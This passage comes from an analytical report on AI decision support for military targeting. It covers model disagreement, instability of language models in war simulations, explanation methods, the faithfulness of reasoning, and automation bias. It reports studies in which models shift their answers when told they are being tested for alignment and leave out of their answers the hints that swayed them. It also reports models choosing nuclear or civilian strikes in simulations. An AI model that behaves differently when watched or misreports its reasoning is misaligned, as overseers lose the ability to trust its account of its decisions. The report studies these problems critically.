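Ambiguity is the share of people whose results depend on the choice of model, and discrepancy is the largest share of results that could change if the developer swapped one model for another. Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy cannot exceed 2*e* + ε, where *e* is the best model's error rate and ε is the most by which a competing model's error rate may exceed it. When two models give different yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot conflict more often than their combined error rates allow. If the best model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a competitor's error rate is within one percentage point of that, the two can conflict on at most 11 per cent of cases.

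One of their examples reaches the limit exactly. It has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, and the right answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. A model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold can get at most 75 cases right. Four different models get exactly 75, but any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on the same case.

Marx and colleagues found a similar effect in real records of American criminal defendants. One model was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one at predicting reoffending, but gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. The choice of model affected the prediction for 44 per cent. These are worst cases, because the method searches for the models whose predictions differ most from the best one's. Two models that developers happened to train would usually differ less.

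D'Amour and colleagues trained an image-recognition model 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The copies were almost equally accurate, at about 76 per cent, yet on average two copies gave different labels to 16 per cent of the test images. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, pairs disagreed on 51 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A quarter of the labels for the unusual photographs were right, so in many of these disagreements both copies were wrong. Copies of a larger model disagreed less often, but their disagreement still rose from 9 per cent on ordinary photographs to 25 per cent on unusual ones.

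Researchers call the cause underspecification, which means that the training data and the accuracy test do not determine which of many possible models training produces. In their medical example, two copies of a model for detecting eye disease gave almost equally reliable probabilities for photographs from the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type. A force that puts a new sensor on its drones would be in the same position. The models date from 2020 and newer ones recognise images far better, but an accuracy test still gives no basis for choosing between two models that do equally well on it.

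### Language models and the wording of the question

Staff may ask a large language model to rank targets without giving it any weights. The ranking then depends on the model's training, the wording of the request and chance, since the software normally draws each next word at random from the likely candidates. The published experiments below, on crises, decisions to go to war and simulated strikes, show how unstable such answers can be, but they do not give an error rate for any system in use.

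Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon, ran the largest of these tests. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they gave eight language models many versions of 151 scenarios and asked every question five times, with the possible answers in random order. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

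How much the answers vary depends heavily on the question. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, the five answers matched in 99 per cent of cases and nearly always opposed acquiring them. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in under 2 per cent of its answers.

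Language models also use background knowledge that is not in the data they receive. In otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. But an officer comparing two systems may find that they used different background knowledge even though staff entered the same data into both.

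The wording of a request can change how much weight a system gives each factor, as well as its answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. Each scenario listed the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high. Chupilkin tried all 32 combinations ten times to work out how much weight each model implicitly gave each factor. Probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and civilian victims became the largest factor in 12 models.

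In the three-target example, this would be like moving from the first set of weights towards the third without anyone ordering it. Most of the change came from the models giving less weight to success and domestic support, though, and they did not clearly give more weight to civilians.

Language can have a similar effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the opponent cannot retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

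Another experiment used a version of the game in which Claude Sonnet's side was already winning. The model launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent, while adding one to reason in Japanese instead gave 37 per cent. Each figure rests on only 30 runs and the game is artificial, but the 93 per cent figure is too far from the other two to be chance. A multinational headquarters could not assume that translating a request leaves the recommendation unchanged.

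Ordinary rewording seems to matter less than these deliberate changes. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for written advice in a crisis over Taiwan and scored how far pairs of answers differed in meaning. A score of 0 means the texts are identical and 1 means they are unrelated, and the researchers took 0.25 as the point where the content starts to differ. All five models scored above 0.25 when they answered the same question repeatedly at normal settings.

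One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73 for inconsistency. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now, and the second advised spending $200 million on automated defence systems for the fleet. According to the paper's abstract, rewording a question can cause more inconsistency than chance does. In the results, rewording that kept the meaning caused about as much inconsistency as a very low randomness setting, and clearly less than the normal setting. It still moved answers past the 0.25 mark, so a model's advice can depend on how the user words the question even with randomness turned off.

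Different models can also act differently from the same starting point. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), language models ran all six countries in a simulated air conflict, choosing from a fixed menu of actions that included strikes on military bases, power stations and hospitals. Across 30 simulations each, LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini is statistically reliable. The three models hardly differed in strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses. All three are now old, and later models may behave differently.

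Newer models make fewer mistakes, but small changes to a question can still cause errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, with names changed, clauses reordered or a picture altered. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When passing a group required answering each of the four variants correctly four times in a row, they passed 85.8 per cent of groups on average. In most of the groups that a leading model failed, it made errors on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time.

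Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. These errors are still relevant to targeting, because an analyst looking at drone footage also has to judge positions and directions and count objects. A model may count the vehicles in one frame correctly and miscount them in the next.

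### Facts, values and noise

Two systems can rank targets P and Q differently because their factual estimates differ, because their values differ, or because of noise. Factual estimates are scores for things that are true or false, such as whether Q is a launcher, and people can check them by looking again or finding another source. Values are expressed in the weights, combination rules and thresholds, which can differ even when the scores are the same. More surveillance cannot settle whether urgency should count more than civilian risk, and that decision belongs to the commander. Noise is variation that reflects neither the world nor anyone's priorities, as when the same model gives two answers to the same question.

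Many real disagreements between systems involve both facts and values. Whether an old survey is still accurate is a question of fact, but anyone who chooses between a neutral score and the worst one to fill the gap is deciding who should bear the risk if the survey is wrong. Training labels also combine the two, since they record both what people saw and what they decided to count as a fighter. The sentence in Chupilkin's experiment in effect changed the models' values, though nobody had decided to change them.

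An officer can tell many of these causes apart with simple checks. Running each system again on identical input shows how much a language model's output varies by chance. Comparing the systems' scores on each criterion shows whether they differ on facts. If the scores match, the difference must lie in how the systems combine them. This comparison is possible only if the software shows the separate scores, and methods meant to explain a finished ranking have their own limits.

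Repeating a run also does not reveal the kind of noise that D'Amour and colleagues measured. A trained image model can give the same answer every time, even though a copy trained with a different random seed would have given another. Detecting this requires several retrained copies, which the developer would have to supply.

Totals can also hide noise. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended a political party to each of 6,022 people twice. The total for each party hardly changed, but 15 per cent of the people got a different recommendation the second time. Stable totals are reassuring in a study of bias towards parties. But a force that checked only whether two runs flagged about the same number of buildings would not notice if some of the buildings were different.

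Breiman suggested combining many competing models, which makes results more stable and often more accurate. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it handles disagreements about values poorly because averaging hides the choice between those values. The average of the three weighted sums puts Q first with 0.70, ahead of R with 0.65 and P with 0.60, although two of the three systems had placed Q second. That average corresponds to a set of weights that no commander picked.

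### What disagreement and agreement can tell a commander

When two systems answer the same yes-or-no questions of fact, a commander can use the number of disagreements to work out the minimum number of errors, even without knowing the right answers. The reasoning is the same as for the limit proved by Marx and colleagues. If the systems assess 1,000 vehicles and disagree about 120, they have made at least 120 errors between them, so at least one system is wrong about at least 6 per cent of the vehicles. The disagreements do not show which system is worse, but they identify the 120 vehicles a person should check first.

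Agreement gives no such guarantee, because two systems can be wrong about the same vehicles. Suppose each is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, about 1 in 100 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If half of each system's errors come from faulty records that both use, it will be about 6 in 100. And for a target whose record is faulty, agreement adds nothing, since both systems will repeat the error however different their weights, training or makers. (Reports on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to an outdated record.)

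Even without a shared record, systems from different companies tend to fail on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues looked at groups of four question variants in which at least three models had failed. On average, the hardest variant accounted for 61 per cent of the failures, compared with the 43 per cent they would expect if each model had failed on a random variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though the models had little trouble with the other three. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a second source, which for the depot could be a new photograph of the surrounding streets that neither system has used.

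## What explanation methods can and cannot tell a commander

An officer who sees headquarters P ranked above launcher Q may want to know which scores produced that ranking, what would reverse it, and whether the scores are accurate. Most explanation methods address the first two questions. They describe the calculation and take its inputs as given, so they can work perfectly without detecting a false input.

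### Dividing a result among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one result. For a weighted sum, anyone can do this by hand. Under the first set of weights, P scores 0.71 and Q scores 0.67, and P's lead of 0.04 breaks down like this:

| Criterion | P's score minus Q's | Weight | Effect on P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | +0.3 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
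| Urgency | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
| Certainty of identification | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Low civilian risk | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Military value is the only factor that favours P, the headquarters, over Q. An officer who doubts that the headquarters is worth so much therefore knows to check the military value assigned to it.

Most learned models are not simple sums, and the effect of one input depends on the others. The usual remedy comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out how it applies to models. Start with none of the inputs revealed, reveal them one at a time, and note how much each one changes the result. Then average over every possible order. The share of input *i* is

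φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here *d* is the number of inputs and *S* is a set of inputs that does not include *i*. The sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the model's result with only the inputs in *S* revealed, so the second bracket is what *i* adds when it joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. (An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number, so 4! is 24.)

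Suppose a model gives a vehicle 1 point if it is both a launcher and armed, and 0 otherwise. If "launcher" is counted first, it adds nothing, and "armed" adds the whole point. In the other order, "launcher" adds the whole point. Averaging the two orders gives each feature half a point.

That calculation started from a vehicle that was neither armed nor a launcher. If it had started from an unarmed launcher, "armed" would have received the full point. Sarpong and Commey use the same arithmetic to show that two attributions can differ and both be correct, because they make different comparisons. The table above compares P with Q. If the software instead compared P with an imaginary target that scores zero on everything, urgency would add 0.06 to P's score. If it compared P with the depot R, urgency would subtract 0.02. A screen that shows "urgency: +0.06" without naming the comparison would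 mislead an officer who is choosing between P and Q.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of inputs. Four inputs have 16 subsets and 20 have more than a million, so the popular tool SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample. SHAP also has to fill in the inputs left out of each subset. Taking replacement values from other cases can produce things that do not exist, such as a concrete bunker moving at 60 kilometres an hour, and the model's output for that bunker then becomes part of the explanation. Another common tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a weighted sum to those outputs. The size of the alterations is a choice, as are the replacement values in SHAP.

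### Disagreement among attribution methods

These choices lead to conflicting explanations of the same result. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had often seen explanations conflict. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

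Recent studies still find such conflicts. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on models that predict credit risk. The two tools had eight of their ten most important features in common but ranked them differently, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted one continuous feature into bands, much as a targeting system might replace a distance in metres with "near" or "far". In up to 94 per cent of cases, the SHAP shares changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The recoding hardly changed the order of the features, though with LIME, running the tool again changed the order more than the recoding did. The study tested only one feature in one dataset. Together, the two studies suggest that an officer can put some trust in which few factors a tool lists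 at the top, less in their order, and very little in the exact numbers.

Better software will not end the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements all at once. Programming mistakes are easier to fix. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an error, found during development, in which the code read LIME's output the wrong way round and reversed every explanation. A test on a model with known behaviour now guards against this. A force could run the same kind of test with the weighted sum above, where arithmetic gives the right answer.

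### Heat maps

For photographs and video, attribution usually takes the form of a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the answer. One method covers small patches in turn and records how much the model's score drops, while another calculates how sensitive the score is to each pixel. A heat map can expose a model that relies on the wrong thing, such as the skin-cancer model that had learned to rely on doctors' ink marks. If the map highlights the tree line and not the lorry, the officer has good reason to reject the label "launcher".

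A bright patch on the lorry itself proves much less. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps. One marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence for a transverse flute, yet they look almost the same. The maps show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. An officer could therefore also ask for the map for the system's second-choice label. If the maps for "launcher" and "crane lorry" match, neither explains why the system chose "launcher".

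An enemy can interfere with heat maps too. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers have shown that deliberate manipulation can produce almost any map while barely changing the prediction.

### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the result. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write it as

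x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where *x* is the actual input, *f* is the model and *d* measures the distance between two inputs. In words, x′ is the nearest input to *x* that gets a different answer.

Q would lead P if P's military value fell from 0.9 to below about 0.83, or if Q's rose from 0.6 to above 0.67. These changes are equally small, so there can be more than one correct counterfactual. Changes that fail to reverse the order are also informative. Even if Q's urgency rose to the maximum of 1, Q would reach only 0.69 and stay second. P's score for low civilian risk would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.1 before Q overtook it. This shows an officer how little civilian risk counts under these weights, which is easy to miss in the table, where that criterion accounts for only 0.01.

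Suppose that P's military value score of 0.9 comes from a report several years old, and that the headquarters staff have since moved out. The attribution still assigns +0.18 to military value, and the counterfactual still puts the tipping point at 0.83. Both describe the calculation correctly, but neither includes the report's date. The counterfactual does at least identify the score that most needs rechecking.

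A program can find counterfactuals by trying many inputs. Language models can also write their own, but these are much less reliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on small tables of incomes, house prices and heart patients. The researchers ran every possible row through each model, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always produced one that worked, but the change was usually far larger than necessary. Asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 returned the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. A similar answer in targeting would tell an officer that P would drop in the ranking if it had no value at all. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often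 made changes too small to work, and on the income data the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models of different sizes on film reviews and logic questions. The share of counterfactuals that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When they asked a model to identify its main reasons before editing the text, its edits matched human reasoning better but were less accurate about the model itself. An explanation can therefore become more convincing while becoming less faithful. The models in both studies are old, and larger ones may do better. Either way, staff can check a counterfactual by running the altered input through the system and seeing whether the ranking changes.

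### Similar cases and confidence scores

Software can also explain a result by showing past cases that it treats as similar. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a system from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare that detects collapsed lungs in medical images. The system selects the examples that should best teach a user why it gave its answer. Radiologists who used it could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Their understanding of the algorithm did not make its diagnosis correct.

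In targeting, similar past cases are useful only to the extent that someone confirmed what they were. Five earlier buildings that resemble P are evidence if soldiers later entered them and found command posts, but they add nothing if they are on file as headquarters only because the same software flagged them. Cases can also be similar in irrelevant ways, such as the season or the camera angle.

Many systems show a confidence score instead of a reason. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes a soldier whose targeting system reports with high confidence that a building contains enemy fighters but gives no indication why. An image classifier typically computes a number for each label, then rescales the numbers to add up to 1. This rescaling does not ensure that eight in ten detections with a score of 0.8 are correct, although the scores look like probabilities. To check, staff have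 to collect past detections with scores near 0.8, including those that nobody attacked, and count how many were real. The result holds only while the cameras and the share of fighters in the population stay much the same.

A confidence score for one target's identity also does not measure how certain the list's order is. Suppose analysts know only that P's military value is between 0.8 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. If the other scores are exact, there is a one in six chance that Q should be first. A screen that only lists P above Q does not show this, though the software could easily calculate and display it.

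### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give fluent reasons for any answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) treats an explanation as faithful if it tends to cite the factors that had a large effect on the answer and omit those that had almost none. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, the model builds its reasoning to justify an answer it already has. In the other, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the conclusion.

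Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing one thing in the question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. When asked why Jordan does this, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to say that Jordan wants to take the credit. Since nothing else in the question changed, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

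*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the working acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for the least faithful model and 89.9 per cent for the most faithful. In a headquarters, someone might introduce such a hint by mentioning in the request that the commander already believes the house is a barracks.

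Users often see only the final answer, which leaves out more than the working does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which the same models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the working but not in the answer. In another 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed 819 misleading hints and mentioned none of them in its answers. Young searched for keywords, which misses paraphrases and can pick up a common word such as "source" by chance, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the working and the answers is too large to be explained by these errors.

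A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's stated reasons help an observer predict what it will do next. Their 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted the answers to 7,000 closely related questions, with and without seeing the reasons. The measure is

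gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the reasons raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, which counts as a gain of 30 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons that another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

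However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The two sets of results are compatible because Young planted misleading hints, while Mayne and Kang's team used ordinary variation between cases, where models have less to leave out. Staff can therefore learn a good deal from stated reasons about how a system tends to behave over many cases. But stated reasons are weak evidence about a single strike, because staff cannot tell a misleading explanation from a good one by reading it.

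Training can make a model's stated reasons better reflect what influenced its answer. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or phrase if it had changed their answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of insertion, so a model trained to disclose one kind of influence may still omit another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's stated reasons, like its answers, can vary from run to run, so testing also requires repeated runs.

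### Readable models and the question of accuracy

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using models that people can read directly, such as the weighted sum for P and Q or a short list of if-then rules. The explainable boosting machine is a more elaborate example. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so anyone can look up exactly what each input contributed. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it is about as accurate as leading opaque methods.

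Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reason for them. Because race is correlated with age and criminal record in American crime data, a simple explanation might attribute a prediction to race when the model never used race. Similarly, an explanation might cite a man's home district when the model had used his telephone contacts, many of whom live there. An officer who then confirmed the man's address would not have checked the evidence the model used.

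The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart in which deep learning scores highest on performance and lowest on explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Rudin calls the necessity of this trade-off a "myth" and points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. (The version in Turek's slides carries the label "notional".)

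She offers two cases from practice. American courts predict reoffending with COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data, some of which dated from the 1890s.

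Other evidence is less favourable to her. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model scored 0.917 and a readable one 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The study concludes that an accurate opaque model with good explanations shows nearly as much as the readable model would have. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger accuracy gaps when the data are complex and the patterns subtle. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that building a readable model as accurate as an opaque one takes a lot of specialist work.

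Whether a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one depends on the targeting task. Finding a launcher in drone footage is an image problem, where Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains. Ranking three listed targets on four scores is a structured problem, where she finds little difference in accuracy between the two. The accuracy objection is weaker still for ranking because no dataset contains the correct weight for urgency against civilian risk, so there is no correct ranking for an opaque model to match more closely. A force could use an opaque network to find the launcher and a readable formula to rank it. The network's certainty score of 0.7 would remain unexplained, but an analyst could compare it with the footage.

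A readable formula also shows what it leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is and that many judges may not know this. An officer who learns that a hospital has moved in next to P can see whether the formula accounts for that, and can add it if not.

### What DARPA's programme delivered

DARPA made the largest military attempt to build AI that is both accurate and explainable. It formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and briefed potential bidders in August 2016 (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still performed well, and to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage them, according to DARPA's web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The teams worked on sorting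 events in mixed media, as an intelligence analyst would, and on autonomous systems in simulated missions. DARPA promised a library of software modules at the end.

Turek's slides describe a method that compares the part of an image a classifier relied on with the evidence it relied on in training, and corrects the answer if they do not match. In a test on similar-looking aircraft, this raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. The slides also describe a tool that helps a person discover whether someone has tampered with a classifier so that a hidden trigger makes it fail. Both are more useful to the engineers who build and test a system than to an officer deciding whether to approve a strike.

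The programme also ran studies with about 12,700 participants, who preferred systems that gave explanations. This preference does not show whether explanations improve people's decisions. Researchers in the wider field have often skipped that question, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that they rarely test explanation methods on people at all.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, by one of DARPA's teams, reports a more basic problem: many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. An explanation of such an agent's success in one setting gives little idea of what it will do in another.

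### Plans that nobody can follow

Hill and Blair (2025), of the US Army War College and the army's cyber command, argue in *Alien Oracles* that the most valuable recommendations will be the hardest to explain, since the more original a machine's plan is, the less a commander will understand it at first. Their main example is a move the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a mistake but which proved decisive. They say that if a machine's reasons do not fit human concepts, any explanation it gives may be a comforting story. They would rather have several independently built systems work on the same problem, with a person stepping in when the systems disagree.

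This is a serious argument about campaign plans, but it applies poorly to individual targets. Go has fixed rules and every game has a result, so experts soon learned that AlphaGo was right. Officers may get no such feedback on a strike. Agreement between systems does not help if they share an outdated record. Staff can still check the facts behind a plan that no one understands. A commander may not see why the bridge should be struck before the depot, but staff can establish whether the bridge is standing and who crosses it.

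Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, instead want more access to the systems. Lindelauf, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, leads the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, and Meerveld is an air force officer. The methods they use in their own research on mission planning assume that small changes in the input lead to small changes in the outcome, an assumption that often fails in war. Users need to know about such assumptions, but companies may keep their methods secret to protect a commercial advantage. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that let trusted government partners audit a system while keeping it closed to the market.

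Such access would let a force's own specialists retrain copies of a model, test its explanations and look at its training data. But Lindelauf and Meerveld themselves warn that explanations of object-detection models often get worse when the data change, which is when a commander most needs them.

### Sources and dates

A display of provenance shows where each piece of information came from, how old it is and who last checked it. It would reveal the old report behind P's score, which an attribution, a counterfactual and a full audit of the model's code would all miss. This requires no analysis of the model, but the system has to keep those details attached to each item as it passes between databases and show them beside the score. The officer would then see the date of the report next to P's 0.9 for military value and could ask for a new photograph.

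A provenance display can also fail. If a database dates each entry by when it was last copied, a years-old observation can carry last week's date. Software that merges several feeds may keep the combined result and drop the sources. A list of sources shows what data the system had, which may differ from what affected the ranking, so provenance complements attribution but does not replace it. When a model flags a man because of a pattern across thousands of telephone records, no officer can read all of those records.

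A language model could screen the records first, but it is a poor judge of their quality. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to sources that described their methods plausibly, while impossible numbers hardly affected the weight they gave. In one comparison, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones on the study's measure for every model, and letting the models reason before answering did not help. A well-written report with an impossible casualty figure could therefore pass this screening and reach the officer as a reliable source.

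## Laboratory studies of decisions made with computer advice under time limits

An explanation or a list of sources is useful only if it helps the officer who reads it make better decisions. Researchers have tested this mostly on students, online workers and doctors. They usually give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow the wrong advice, with or without an explanation or a time limit. Two of the experiments below involve missiles, and most of the others use civilian tasks, such as solving puzzles or reading medical images.

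### Missile planning

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, for example to a mobile launcher that has just started transmitting. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked whether software should recommend which missile to redirect. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave each a paper table of missiles and targets, showing which missiles could reach the new target and how much time was left to redirect each one. In one of two trials, the table also had circles, shaded from white to black, that ranked the three candidate missiles by how well they suited the target. For half of the students, the recommendation was wrong because the ranking formula could not take into account a piece of intelligence.

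Students decided significantly faster with the ranking and were not significantly more or less accurate overall, but they made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. They took about as long in both cases, so the conflicting intelligence does not seem to have made them stop and think. Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype would list every missile that could reach the target and leave the ranking to the operator. That was cautious, since the finding rests on one decision by each of 32 students who had bad advice. The experiment measured how quickly students decided but did not vary the time they were allowed.

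Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues varied time pressure in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010). Sixteen people, mostly from MIT, matched missiles to missions on a screen. They could work by hand or call up an automatic plan, which met all the fixed requirements but was usually not the best possible. Everyone did the task twice, with five minutes each time. In one run, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to plan again.

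The odds of using the automatic plan more often were about twice as high in the rushed run. Performance did not differ significantly, but with 16 participants the study could have detected only a large difference. The rushed run also required a second plan, which gave participants a reason to use the automation again regardless of time pressure. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant with the best score in the rushed run accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then changed one pair of missiles. Relying more on the automation was sensible here because its plans were always usable, so the study could not show automation bias, which can appear only when some of the advice is wrong.

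### Haste and reliance

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people online 20 minutes of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, participants used written rules to choose the best medicine for a sick alien. Half saw a timer for the whole session and another that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time was up, though they could carry on. The computer recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, always with a short reason. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

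Each cell in the table gives the result without timers and then with them. An inferior medicine counts as half a point towards accuracy, and the last column gives the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed.

| Advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
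| Shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

When the advice appeared with the puzzle, people followed 59 per cent of the flawed advice with a timer and 41 per cent without one. Timers lowered their average accuracy by only three points, compared with 15 for people who had no advice, because the advice was right more often than hurried people were on their own. A force that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that haste did little harm, and would miss the increase in flawed advice followed.

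In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and their reliance on the computer's advice did not increase significantly under time pressure. Participants who had worked with a timer kept up much the same pace once it was removed, which weakened the comparison. If officers behave the same way, one who has spent the morning clearing a queue may also rush a decision about a target that could wait an hour.

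Many military judgements are estimates, such as the number of civilians in a building, and advice can distort these without anyone accepting or rejecting it outright. Researchers often measure this pull as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

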